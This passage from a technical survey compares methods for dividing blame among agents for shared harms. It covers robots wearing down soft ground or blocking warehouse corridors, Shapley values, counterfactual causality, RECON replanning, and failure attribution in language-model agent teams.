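Blaming whichever robot makes the eleventh crossing makes the result depend on the timetable. That crossing is A's third if the robots take turns in the order A to E, but D's second if each robot finishes all its trips before the next one starts. The robots make the same trips either way, so the eleventh crossing is a poor guide to who wore out the ground.

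It works better as a rule that the robots know in advance. If they can see the count and a detour loses them less than 30, every robot that arrives after the tenth crossing has a reason to go round. The result is five detours, the fewest that protect the ground. But the rule also rewards robots for crossing early. Under the second timetable, D takes two detours and E takes three, while the others take none.

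The Shapley value averages over all orders, so it does not depend on the timetable and gives each robot one fifth of the harm. A's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because one other robot has to change before A's choice can determine whether the harm occurs. This correctly reflects that two robots would have to stay away entirely to protect the ground, but not that the robots could also protect it by giving up one crossing each.

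If we count single crossings instead of robots, each crossing has a degree of responsibility of 1/5, because four others have to be removed before it makes a difference. The Shapley value of each crossing is 2, which adds up to the same 6 per robot as before. In this example, the designer's choice between counting robots and counting crossings changes the degree of responsibility but not the Shapley shares.

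The threshold produces the zeros in the first row, as it does in the corridor. With a penalty of 6 for every crossing after the tenth, the difference rewards would total 90 for the same harm of 30.

A designer could also avoid assigning blame by allowing each robot two crossings. This replaces the shared limit with a local one, so each robot can plan alone by counting its own crossings. However, this can waste crossings. If A needs only one, no other robot can use its spare unless the robots communicate.

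### Joint rewards for past events

The transition-independent model of Becker and colleagues already allows rewards to depend on the past. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains that the model's reward can change when certain events have occurred in both agents' histories. An event is a particular combination of state, action and next state that can occur at most once, such as a rover collecting a sample at a certain site. Goldman and Zilberstein explain that two such events can be worth more together than separately, or they can be worth less, for example when both rovers waste resources on the same experiment.

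For two agents, the value of a joint policy is

V = V₁ + V₂ + Σ cₖ · P₁(k) · P₂(k)

V₁ and V₂ are the values of the agents' own tasks. For the kth pair of events, cₖ is the joint reward or penalty, and P₁(k) and P₂(k) are the probabilities that agent 1's event and agent 2's event occur. The probabilities multiply because neither agent affects the other's transitions.

This is enough to express a small version of the soft-ground problem. Suppose two robots cross up to three times each, and the penalty of 30 applies after more than four crossings. If each robot's state includes its own count, three terms describe the harm:

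- −30 if A makes a second crossing and B a third
- −30 if A makes a third crossing and B a second
- +30 if both make a third crossing, which corrects the double penalty

However, the description grows quickly. With five robots and a limit of ten crossings, 121 of the 1,024 possible combinations of crossing counts damage the ground. If the ground can recover, the description grows further because when the robots cross also matters. With 100 time steps, even two robots have 10,000 possible pairs of crossing times.

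The model also requires that agents don't observe each other's events. A robot that can see fresh ruts violates this requirement because it learns something about what the others did.

Becker and colleagues find the best joint policy with the algorithm mentioned earlier, the coverage set algorithm, which covers every policy B might follow. B's policy affects A only by adding a reward of cₖ · P₂(k) to A's kth event. Each pair of events can add a dimension to the space of these extra rewards, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

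Later methods need less computation when few events interact. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* describes a reformulation by Marek Petrik and Shlomo Zilberstein that compresses the joint rewards and takes better advantage of sparse ones. In *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)*, Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues (2015) solved some problems that could not be solved before, though their agents can all observe the full joint state. Such methods are poorly suited to a limit on total damage because it links every robot's crossings to every other robot's.

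### When an early action changes later ones

The calculations so far assume that the other robots would have kept to their timetables. Suppose instead that each robot chooses one route for all three of its trips. A chooses first, and B follows any fresh tracks it finds. C, D and E always cross the soft ground. If A had taken the detour, B would have followed, leaving only nine crossings of the soft ground. So A could have prevented the harm by itself, but a program that removes A and replays B's recorded route would count twelve crossings and find no difference in harm.

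*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) defines causes for settings where agents see only part of the situation. Its causal model includes each agent's *information state*, everything the agent uses to choose its action. The definition starts from the smallest sets of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. Within each set, an action is part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information after the changes. The remaining actions form a *contingency*, which also has to change but isn't itself to blame.

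In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water and does so at the first. The assassin would otherwise have used the second, so saving the victim requires intervening at both chances. A simple counterfactual test therefore counts the assassin's decision not to add poison the second time as part of the cause, which is absurd. Under the new definition, only the first poisoning is a cause, because the assassin would have had different information at the second chance if the water had not already been poisoned.

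The backup plan also lowers the assassin's degree of responsibility, as Chockler and Halpern define it, from 1 to 1/2, because two actions have to change. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this reduction by not counting the agent's own contingency actions. With this change, a robot can't halve its responsibility for worn ground by planning to cross later if it doesn't cross now.

They also propose averaging an agent's share over all the causes instead of taking the highest value, with weights that the designer chooses. The weights matter a great deal in the example with tracks, which has seven causes. A's choice is a cause by itself, and so is each pair of choices by B, C, D and E. Taking the highest value gives A a degree of 1 and the others 1/2. Averaging over all seven causes with equal weights gives each of the others 3/14, because they appear in more causes, and A only 1/7, even though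 A could have prevented the harm by itself.

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared their definition with Halpern's modified one in tests with the card game Goofspiel. In most games with twelve actions, Halpern's definition treated at least two actions as causes even though the player would have had different information. Correcting for such problems changed the players' total degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. Searching for causes also takes a lot of computation because there are so many possibilities. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) reduces this computation by using Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising combinations.

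### Splitting an action's effect

An agent's early action can affect the outcome directly or by changing what others do. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure how much of the effect passes through a chosen group of agents. They compare three versions of events:

1. The agent takes the alternative action, and everyone responds.
2. Everything happens as it actually did.
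3. The agent keeps its actual action, but the chosen group acts as in version 1 and everyone else as in version 2.

The agent-specific effect is the outcome in version 3 minus the outcome in version 2. For B in the tracks example, version 3 has A on the soft ground and B on the detour. That still makes twelve crossings, so the effect through B is zero.

| A's route | B's route | Crossings | Penalty |
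|---|---|---|---|
| Soft ground | Soft ground | 15 | 30 |
| Soft ground | Detour | 12 | 30 |
| Detour | Soft ground | 12 | 30 |
| Detour | Detour | 9 | 0 |

Changing only A's route also has no effect. But when B responds to A's choice, that choice makes a difference of 30, so the two separate effects don't add up to the total effect.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, give a formula that always adds up:

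total effect = effect through agents − reverse state-specific effect

The effect through agents is the change in the outcome when the first action stays the same but all later actions become those that would have followed the alternative. The reverse state-specific effect is the change when the alternative and everyone's responses to it are the starting point, and only the first action is switched back to the original. With penalties as negative numbers, the effect through agents is −30 − (−30) = 0. The reverse effect is −30 − 0 = −30, since putting A back on the soft ground causes the damage again. Subtracting the reverse effect from the effect through agents gives the total effect, 0 − (−30) = 30.

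The formula thus attributes the whole 30 to A's crossings and nothing to B's response, although both had to change. This result depends on the order of the comparison, since changing A's route first and B's second would give an equally valid sum that attributes all 30 to B's response. When a harm is overdetermined, the split is weak evidence of which path mattered more unless there is a separate reason for choosing one order.

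Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the effect through agents among the individual agents. In a test with two simulated delivery robots and a language model that gave them instructions, they made one robot pick up a different object. The language model then sent that robot to a different destination, but it received no share of the effect because its instructions changed the outcome only through the robot's movements. An investigator who used these shares to assign blame would therefore overlook an agent that causes harm only by giving orders.

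The method assigns the remaining effect to states at different times, in proportion to how much uncertainty about the effect each state resolves. In the soft-ground example nothing is random, so there is no uncertainty and every state receives a score of zero. So the method can't show when damage accumulated if the damage was predictable.

The main test uses a simulated patient with sepsis. At each step, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician can override the recommendation. In one failed case, the clinician followed a recommendation for mechanical ventilation at step 10. Overriding it with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, would have had an 82% chance of success. Of this effect, 45.6% passed through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI system, and 54.4% through the patient's condition. If the clinician couldn't have predicted the AI system's responses,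 Triantafyllou and colleagues would assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it.

They also examined 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI system differed from their combined effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley shares always added up to the combined effect. The clinician's share fell as the clinician trusted the AI system more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it.

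Much of an action's effect can come from how other agents respond to it. In the earlier sepsis experiments of Triantafyllou and colleagues, the clinician overrode the AI system's recommendations fairly rarely at a trust level of 0.6. Even so, the effect through the clinician was above 0.75 for close to 40% of the system's most consequential actions.

These experiments resemble cumulative harm more closely than the corridor does, because the patient's condition depends on earlier treatments. But they involve two agents taking turns with one patient, and the outcome is either success or failure. They don't test cases where many agents each add a little to the same damage.

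The calculations also need an assumption about chance, since nobody observes what the same random events would have led to after a different action. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the possible values of each variable have a known order, and that a higher random draw never produces a lower value. In a test with six agents moving through a graph, using the wrong order could cause large errors.

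### Credit over time and predicted risk

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, divide credit for an outcome among one agent's actions at different times. Their program replaces some actions with choices from a baseline policy and simulates what would have followed, reusing the original random events wherever the situation is unchanged. An action's Shapley value is its average contribution to the difference in the outcome.

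Dividing credit this way helped an agent learn from delayed rewards. In one 100-step task, only the first and last actions could matter, and every reward included random noise. At a noise level of 3, the method succeeded more often than all the other methods tested. In another task, the agent had to choose correctly at every step to get the full reward. The other methods were failing by the time the chain reached 15 steps, while this one kept working on longer chains, though it needed 16 extra simulated runs per episode.

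None of these tasks involves several agents or accumulating harm. If the method were applied to the soft ground with the detour as the baseline, it would assign 2 to each of the fifteen crossings. But Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the baseline during training. If that policy always crosses, replacing one crossing with another changes nothing, so the method assigns zero to every crossing. This baseline is useful for comparing an action with the agent's usual behaviour, but it can't detect harm from that behaviour.

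Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, use responsibility to train self-driving cars that merge onto a highway among human drivers. For each possible action, a model predicts eight ways the next five steps could unfold and averages the risk in the worst two. A car's responsibility is based on

max(0, risk of its actual action − average risk under a safer policy)

The program calculates this for each affected car, weights it by how strongly the cars influence each other, and averages it over the episode. Cars with more responsibility then have to reduce their predicted risk more in training.

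In dense traffic, CARGO completed 31% of merges without a crash, compared with 18.7% for the best other method, and crashes fell from 10.7% to 4.7%. Teng and colleagues also tested a version that divided responsibility equally. It crashed in 6.7% of episodes and completed only 13% of merges, and the average speed fell from 22 to 14 metres per second. With medium traffic, equal responsibility gave almost the same success rate (49.7% against 50.7%), but traffic was again much slower. The main benefit of targeting the responsible cars therefore seems to be that the others don't slow down unnecessarily.

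The only harms in these tests are collisions and near misses, so the tests don't show whether CARGO can handle damage that accumulates. CARGO limits each car's total risk over an episode, much like an allowance of crossings, but the risk at each step depends only on the current traffic. Its five-step forecast would also miss damage that appears more than five steps ahead. A longer forecast would help only partly, because prediction errors accumulate. Even with a longer forecast, one robot's safer choice would still leave too many crossings of the soft ground unless other robots responded to it.

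## Replanning with individual penalties

A local penalty has no effect until the agent plans again. In RECON, each robot replans with lexicographic value iteration, which Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib introduced in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015). They tested it on a car that can drive itself on some roads. The driver's first aim is to arrive quickly, and the second is to steer by hand as little as possible.

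### Filtering actions, then reducing the penalty

Ordinary value iteration solves an MDP by starting every state at a value of 0, then repeatedly recalculating each state's value from the immediate reward and the current values of the states that could come next. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.95 the error at least halves every 14 sweeps.

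The lexicographic version runs this procedure once for each objective. The first run uses only the task reward and produces the task's Q-values, Q₁(s, a). The program then keeps only the actions that are good enough for the task, as in the coordination method described earlier:

A₂(s) = { a : max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η }

where η is the slack for one step. The second run looks for the lowest expected local penalty, using only the actions that are left:

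Q₂(s, a) = Rᵢ(s) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · min Q₂(s′, a′)

Rᵢ is the robot's table of local penalties, and the minimum is over the actions in A₂(s′). An action can therefore look harmful even if nothing happens immediately, because every acceptable route from the next state leads through the corridor.

Suppose robot A is at a junction with three routes.

| Route | Task value Q₁ (minutes, as a negative number) | Expected local penalty Q₂ |
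|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −10 | 9 |
| Detour | −13 | 2 |
| Long loop | −18 | 0 |

If η is 2, only the corridor passes the filter. If η is 3, the detour also passes, and A takes it because its penalty is 2, while the corridor's is 9. If η is 8, all three routes pass, and A takes the loop, which takes five minutes longer than the detour but avoids its penalty of 2. Among the routes within the slack, the algorithm picks the one with the lowest penalty, regardless of how much time it adds.

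Wray and colleagues prove that the rule η = (1 − γ) · δ keeps the total loss within the total slack δ from any state, and note that a designer can relax the rule in practice. They also show that some lexicographic plans are not optimal for any weighted sum of the objectives, so a designer can't always get the same behaviour by choosing a conversion rate between minutes and harm.

The filter protects the task but can reject good plans. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) instead limits only the total expected loss, however it is spread over the steps. By that standard, the plans from lexicographic value iteration can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. The best plan may also have to choose actions at random. In the paper's example, the slack is 0.3, one route has a task cost of 0 and a harm of 1, and the other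 has a task cost of 1 and no harm. A robot that always takes the same route has to take the harmful one, but taking the harmless route 30% of the time uses exactly the slack and lowers the expected harm to 0.7.

Randomizing can help even more when the harm is joint. Suppose A and B in Case I are each allowed an average delay of one minute, and the detour adds three minutes. If each independently takes the detour a third of the time, the probability that both are in the corridor is 4/9, and the expected harm falls from 12 to 5.3. Lexicographic value iteration can't find this plan because it picks one action per state.

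Finding the best plan takes more computation, but not always much more. In a racetrack problem with about 75,000 states, linear programming took 813 seconds and the heuristic search methods of Miura and colleagues took 26 to 51 seconds.

Both runs above add up rewards or penalties over time. If the worst moment matters more than the total, a designer can rank plans by their highest penalty instead. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) includes the highest value so far in the state, then filters actions in the same way.

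### Which numbers in the table matter

Multiplying all of A's local penalties by the same positive number doesn't change its plan. The filter uses only task values, and every Q₂ is multiplied by that number, so the least harmful action stays the same. If the penalties in the junction example were multiplied by ten, A would compare 90, 20 and 0 and make the same choices.

The total blame therefore matters less for planning than the comparison of blame rules might suggest. In Case II, the Shapley value assigns a total of 12 and the Banzhaf index 18, but both give A a positive penalty inside the corridor and none outside, so with a single corridor A's plan would be the same under either rule. The size of a penalty does matter when an agent weighs it against time, as in the strategies that anticipate responsibility, or when a designer compares robots to decide which should replan.

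Adding the same constant to every option doesn't change how the options compare. Ilin and Richtárik (2026) point this out in *Local Work, Global Progress* for teams of language-model agents that each improve one part of a shared plan. But adding a constant to every minute does change the comparison, because longer routes accumulate more of it.

This is a problem for RECON, which also blames robots outside the corridor. A's blame, averaged over the possible positions of the other three robots, was 3 in the corridor and 1.125 outside. Suppose the corridor route takes ten minutes, with only one in the corridor, and the detour takes 13. Ignoring discounting, A's penalty is 3 + 9 × 1.125 = 13.1 on the corridor route and 13 × 1.125 = 14.6 on the detour. A stays on the corridor route even if it has enough slack for the detour, because the detour means four more minutes outside the corridor, where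 A is still blamed. If robots outside received no blame, A would take the detour.

Wrong differences between penalties can also cause useless detours. In Case I, RECON gives D a blame of 2 although D is nowhere near the corridor. Suppose D is in aisle 1 while A and B block the corridor, and in aisle 2 after they have left. D's table then has a penalty of 2 for aisle 1 and 0 for aisle 2. When D replans, it avoids aisle 1 as far as its slack allows, which makes its trip longer without helping the workers. Even a difference of 0.01 would be enough, because the second run reduces the penalty however much time that takes, as long as it stays within the slack.

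### When every robot moves at once

RECON's penalties describe the harm that occurs when all the robots follow their naive policies. Once the robots replan, they meet in new places, where the old penalties may be missing or wrong.

Suppose A and B are the only robots, and a second corridor opens south of the first. The north corridor takes 10 minutes and the south corridor takes 11. Two large shelves in the same corridor cause a harm of 12. Each robot has at least a minute of slack and sees only its own table.

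| Round | Each robot's penalty: north | Each robot's penalty: south | Both robots take | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive policies | 0 | 0 | North | 12 |
| After first blame | 6 | 0 | South | 12 |
| After second blame | 0 | 6 | North | 12 |

Each robot's response is sensible on its own, but the harm never falls. Keeping the old penalties doesn't help, because both corridors then have a penalty of 6, and if the robots break the tie by choosing the faster route, both return to the north corridor. The solution is for only one robot to go south, which adds one minute in total.

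Traffic planners have had the same problem on a much larger scale. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes a simulation with about 300,000 planned trips. After each simulated morning, a program rerouted some trips using the latest travel times, as if no other trips would change. Traffic swung back and forth between alternative routes, even though the program randomly distorted each driver's travel times by up to 30% to spread them out across routes. To fix this, the program rerouted only 20% of trips in the first round, then 10%, and later 5%. After ten rounds, the share of vehicles that missed a turn because they were in the wrong lane had fallen from about 16% to under 6%. Part of the improvement probably came from lighter traffic, since about 10% fewer trips crossed the area by then.

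The starting routes also affect whether agents switch together. In *Re-routing game* (2024), vehicles that all started on their shortest paths tended to switch together, which led to poor routes overall. When the starting routes minimised the total cost, the switches were almost uncorrelated. Naive policies resemble the first case, because each robot begins with the route that is best for itself.

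### Predicting penalties for new situations

Rustagi and Saisubramanian train a supervised learning model on the blame values from the naive policies to estimate penalties for local states the robots have not yet visited. In a second version, they add counterfactual data to the training set, such as the blame a robot would have received with a different shelf.

In the warehouse, the predictor uses the size of the shelf, its processing stage and whether the robot is in a narrow corridor, but not the robot's position. It can therefore apply penalties learned in one corridor to another. In the example above, it would give both corridors a penalty of 6 after the first round, so the robots would no longer switch to the south corridor as if it were safe.

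But the predictor also has no information about where the other robots are, so it can't send A north and B south. If the only alternative is too slow, both robots stay in the north corridor and block it. If a 13-minute detour is within their slack, both take it. This reduces the harm to zero, but the robots lose six minutes in total when one would have been enough.

Counterfactual data doesn't change this. RECON's counterfactuals change features such as the shelf and leave the robots where they are, so the model can learn from them that large shelves cause side effects, but not what happens after several robots change their routes.

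In the reef problem, the predictor uses only the type of sample (A, B or none) and whether there is coral nearby. These inputs have six possible combinations, so any learning method produces a table of six numbers. The most useful rule such a table can represent is that a robot should keep away from coral while it carries a sample, which is good advice but doesn't take other robots into account.

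### Updating only some of the robots

A simple way to stop robots from all moving at once is to let only some of them replan. Rustagi and Saisubramanian rank the robots by blame and update those at the top.

How well this works depends on the blame rule and the number of robots updated. In Case I, RECON assigns blame of 4 each to A and B and 2 each to C and D. Updating one of the four robots sends either A or B on the detour, which is all that is needed. Updating two sends both, so one makes the detour unnecessarily.

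In Case II, RECON assigns 3 to every robot, including D, so all four tie. If the designer updates two robots at random, the chance of opening the corridor is one half, because three of the six possible pairs include D and would leave two large shelves inside. The Shapley value assigns nothing to D, so the top two would always be robots that are blocking the corridor.

The ranking also ignores slack. A robot with a high blame value but no acceptable alternative plan uses up an update without changing anything. Ranking the robots by how much harm they can avoid within their slack would make more sense, although this requires planning for each robot before choosing which plans to adopt.

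### Taking turns and checking the result

When robots take turns, each can respond to what the previous ones have decided. After A moves to the south corridor, the program recalculates the penalties, and B has no reason to move.

Several proofs support this approach for agents that learn. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Multi-Level Communication* (2022) and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* both show, under idealised conditions, that the team's result never gets worse if one agent at a time improves its policy while the others stay fixed. The learning agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and any gain it makes also improves the team's result.

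Each agent needs up-to-date information when it replans. *Order Matters* (2023) explains that if agents take turns but all learn from the same recorded runs, improvement at each turn is no longer guaranteed, because the recordings show the team as it was before the first agent changed. RECON's penalties would have the same weakness if the program calculated them once and then let the robots replan one after another, since B would still have a penalty for the north corridor after A had left it.

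The guarantees can also be weak in practice. *SAT* (2026), a method for training teams of language models, proves that the improvement at each turn is at least

estimated gain − [2γ/(1 − γ)²] · A · √(D/2) − estimation error

for any order of turns. A is the largest advantage that an action can have, and D measures how far the agent's policy has moved. With γ = 0.95, the factor in square brackets is 760, so the formula guarantees an improvement only when the policy changes very little. It guarantees nothing for a robot that switches outright from the corridor to the detour, because D is then infinite.

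A planner with a model of the harm can avoid this difficulty by checking each proposed change before adopting it. Ilin and Richtárik do this with a program that scores each agent's proposal against the current joint plan, then tests combinations of proposals and adopts the best combination. In the example with two corridors, A's move south alone would reduce the harm by 12, and so would B's, but making both moves would not reduce it. The program would therefore adopt only one of them.

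They tested the approach on nine simulated robots on a 16 × 16 grid, with three language-model agents each planning for three robots. Each agent's score for a plan included any collisions, revealed by earlier checks, that the plan would cause with other agents' robots on their current routes. The agents found collision-free plans in every run, but rarely did so without this information. Adopting the best combination of proposals, instead of only those that could not interfere with each other, reduced search time by about 30%.

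This method can also fail, because Ilin and Richtárik assume that whenever the joint plan can be improved, at least one agent can improve it alone. Case II violates this assumption. No single detour reduces the harm, so no agent proposes one, and the method has no combinations to test.

RECON's blame could help here by giving A, B and C a reason to propose detours, even though no single detour would help. A program could then test the eight combinations of those three proposals and find that any two detours open the corridor. With 25 robots there are over 33 million combinations, but the program could start with all the proposed detours and cancel them one at a time for as long as the harm stays at zero. Nobody seems to have tested these methods together, and they would still need care when the detours get crowded.

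Rustagi and Saisubramanian considered repeating the whole blame calculation after each round of replanning, but decided against it because it takes a lot of computation and doesn't guarantee an improvement in every round. A program could store the best joint plan found so far and return to it at the end. That wouldn't stop the robots from switching back and forth between the two corridors, but the final plan would be no worse than the first.

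A single agent's policies can also conflict with each other. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) uses lexicographic value iteration to compute a separate policy for each context, such as highways and construction zones. Combining these policies can make the agent go in circles and never reach its goal. The paper resolves these conflicts by fixing the actions for the more important contexts and replanning the others around them, so the planning is again done in turns.

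### RECON in three simulated domains

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three grid worlds:

- **Reef.** Underwater robots modelled on salps, which are marine animals that can form chains, collect chemical samples on a 20 × 20 grid. Harm occurs when several robots carrying samples are close to coral.
- **Kitchen.** On a 15 × 15 grid, 80% of the agents cook soup and 20% clean. Harm occurs when food comes near the garbage bins.
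- **Warehouse.** Robots fetch shelves, have them processed and return them on a 15 × 15 grid. Harm occurs when several robots carry shelves through the same narrow corridor.

In each domain, an agent earns 100 for finishing its task and loses 1 for each step before that. A move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent slips to a neighbouring square. The results are averages over five layouts per domain, which differ only in the position of the coral, bins or corridors.

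In the first experiment, 25 agents planned their tasks, and between 10% and 100% of them then replanned, starting with those with the most blame. Under RECON, the penalty in the reef and the warehouse levelled off once half of the agents had replanned, while the penalty in the kitchen kept falling steadily. The difference reward lowered the penalty in the reef but did no better than the naive policies in the other two domains.

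In the remaining simulations, half of the agents replanned. As the team grew from 10 to 100 agents, both versions of RECON with a predictor consistently had lower penalties than the other methods. Adding counterfactual data helped in only a few cases. When all the agents replanned, the penalties fell further, by more than 60%. This is hard to reconcile with the levelling-off at 50% in two of the domains, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian don't explain the difference.

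Run times grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The considerate reward was fastest because it plans for only one agent. The difference reward was next, then RECON, then the versions with a predictor. Even with 100 agents, the predictor added little time. These results support the claim that RECON scales to large teams, at least when the penalty is as easy to evaluate as it is here.

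### How strong the comparison is

All three domains use the logarithmic penalty, which a method can lower just by keeping individual agents away from sensitive places. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also designed the warehouse so that robots can finish their tasks without using a corridor. A robot can therefore do well by avoiding corridors instead of learning to share them.

The same penalty discourages spreading robots across corridors. With both of its constants set to 1, ten robots in one corridor incur a penalty of 2.4. If half of them move to a second corridor and each corridor counts separately, the total rises to 3.6. That may be right for workers who can use whichever corridor is free. But it means the experiments can't show whether RECON would spread robots sensibly when each corridor has room for a few.

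The two main competitors are not in their usual form. Instead of the penalty without the agent, Rustagi and Saisubramanian's difference reward subtracts the highest penalty among the agent's alternatives:

Bᵢ(s) = R(s) − max R(s′)

When penalties are positive numbers, comparing an agent with its worst alternative gives the smallest possible difference, though the paper describes this as an aggressive way to assign blame. RECON instead compares the agent with its best alternative. Using the worst alternative may be one reason why the difference reward had no effect in the kitchen and the warehouse.

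Their considerate reward uses the other agents' blame, R(s) − Bᵢ(s), so it also differs considerably from that of Alamdari and colleagues, which estimates how well others will fare. In the four-robot example, when two other robots are already blocking the corridor, RECON assigns A a blame of 3 if it joins them and 2 if it stays outside. The others' blame is then 9 or 10, respectively. If this counts as a penalty, A is better off in the corridor.

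The experiments do not compare RECON with the Shapley value or direct coordination, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian rule out as unsuitable for large teams. However, their simulated penalties depend only on how many agents share a feature, so agents with the same features are interchangeable and the Shapley value is easy to calculate. For harms without this structure, Natan and colleagues show that approximate Shapley values can be practical for moderate numbers of events. A test with four to seven robots would also have allowed a comparison with the coordination method that Saisubramanian co-developed with Choudhury and others. The results therefore show that RECON can reduce harm, but not that its way of dividing blame is better than the alternatives.

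### Two physical robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested RECON on two mobile robots that carried boxes of different sizes, marked by colour, to their destinations. They compared it with the naive policies, the difference reward and the considerate reward, and ran the predictor with and without counterfactual data. They present the test as a demonstration that RECON can reduce side effects outside simulation.

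However, the test doesn't require the robots to cause harm together. According to the project page, the penalty applies when "either or both robots" carry boxes over marked spots on the floor, so a robot could avoid it by planning around the marks without considering the other robot. The experiment does show that the replanned routes work on real machines, but it provides little evidence about blame for joint harm.

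### Penalising conflicts during training

A more recent experiment, in *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026), tested a joint penalty on harm that no agent could cause alone. Five simulated agents chose among 12 tasks on a 10 × 6 grid. If several agents picked the same task, the closest one kept it and the others lost a turn. In one version, the training reward was reduced by 1 for each agent that lost a turn this way. The evaluation left the penalty out, so both versions had the same measure of task performance. Each result is an average over five training runs.

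| Learning method | Reduction in conflict rate | Conflict rate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FDQN | 22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | 11.7% | 0.124 |
| IQL | 3.8% | 0.233 |

The penalty reduced conflicts modestly and changed task return by less than 0.4% for every method. The choice of learning method affected conflicts more. In the reported figures, FDQN had a conflict rate of about 0.097 without a penalty, well below IQL's rate with one. IQL agents learn independently, which may explain why they had trouble avoiding choices that are bad only in combination.

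These conflicts waste the team's own time, so they are not strictly side effects. The program also penalized the team according to how many agents lost a turn and didn't divide blame among the agents that caused the conflict. The experiment therefore supports adding a penalty for joint harm, but it doesn't test whether blame assignment would work better.

Low interference can also mean that agents are doing very little. In a separate warehouse test by Cardei and colleagues, one group of four robots had 0.16% of its moves cancelled because of other robots, while another group had 2.27%. But the first group made an average of 0.12 deliveries per episode, and the second made 2.7. RECON's main simulation results report penalties and run times, so they don't show how much of the reduction in harm came from robots taking longer over their tasks.

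## Assigning blame from the records of language-model agents

A program can calculate what would have happened if robot A had carried a small shelf, because the warehouse model includes a formula for the harm. Nobody has a comparable formal model for a team of language-model agents. Each agent reads and writes text and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and nobody can list the probabilities of its possible next messages. An investigator therefore has to assign blame by reading the log of a run, rerunning the team with something changed, or training another language model to judge logs.

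Most research of this kind explains why a team failed at its task, but a joint side effect can occur even when every agent succeeds. The robots that block the corridor all deliver their shelves, so a method for finding the cause of a failed task would not apply.

### One agent and one step

The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 failed runs. Magentic-One, a team that people designed by hand, produced 58 of them. Teams that a program called CaptainAgent put together produced the other 126. For each run, a method has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the decisive step as

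i* = min { i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }

Z is 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds. τᵢ is the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step i had acted correctly. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed, and the responsible agent is the one that took it. In practice, experts chose the benchmark's labels by discussing the logs, so the labels treated as correct are judgements about runs that never took place.

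This definition works badly for the corridor, even if a designer counts a blocked corridor as a failure. In Case I, correcting either A's or B's route would open the corridor, so all the blame goes to whichever robot acted first. In Case II, no single correction opens it, so no step is decisive.

The benchmark came with three simple methods, which gave a language model the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in successive halves. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, these methods found the exact step in 5% to 7% of the hand-crafted runs and 16% to 18% of the algorithm-generated ones. Random guessing found it in 4% and 19% of these runs, respectively.

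The best results found from 2026 are much higher. Liao and colleagues' own method, EMFA, identifies which earlier steps each step drew information from, then traces the wrong answer back through them. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then judges, for each of at most four candidates, whether correcting it would have saved the task. If several corrections would have worked, fixed rules choose between them, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out, so the result depends partly on a convention about responsibility.

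*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) traces where each agent's information came from and also checks whether the agent used it correctly. In the paper's example, a program correctly finds that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. Tracing alone shows only that the answer came from the program. Adding the check raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over tracing alone.

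The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Judge model | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Whole log at once | Jev | 50.0 | 24.1 | 64.3 | 50.0 |
| BLADE | Jev | 58.6 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |

EMFA's lead over BLADE in step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs is one run out of 58. The choice of judge matters more. With Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, the simplest method matches EMFA's step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs. Even at the best agent accuracy in the table, a penalty would fall on the wrong agent in about a quarter of the runs.

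### Running the team again

Rerunning an agent should give stronger evidence of why it failed than reading its log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a judge who only reads a finished log cannot tell the cause of a failure from something that happened alongside it. Under their proposed standard, an investigator freezes a run partway through, changes only the part of the history blamed for the failure, and lets the same agent continue. The investigator must also measure how faithfully the frozen state reproduces the original run.

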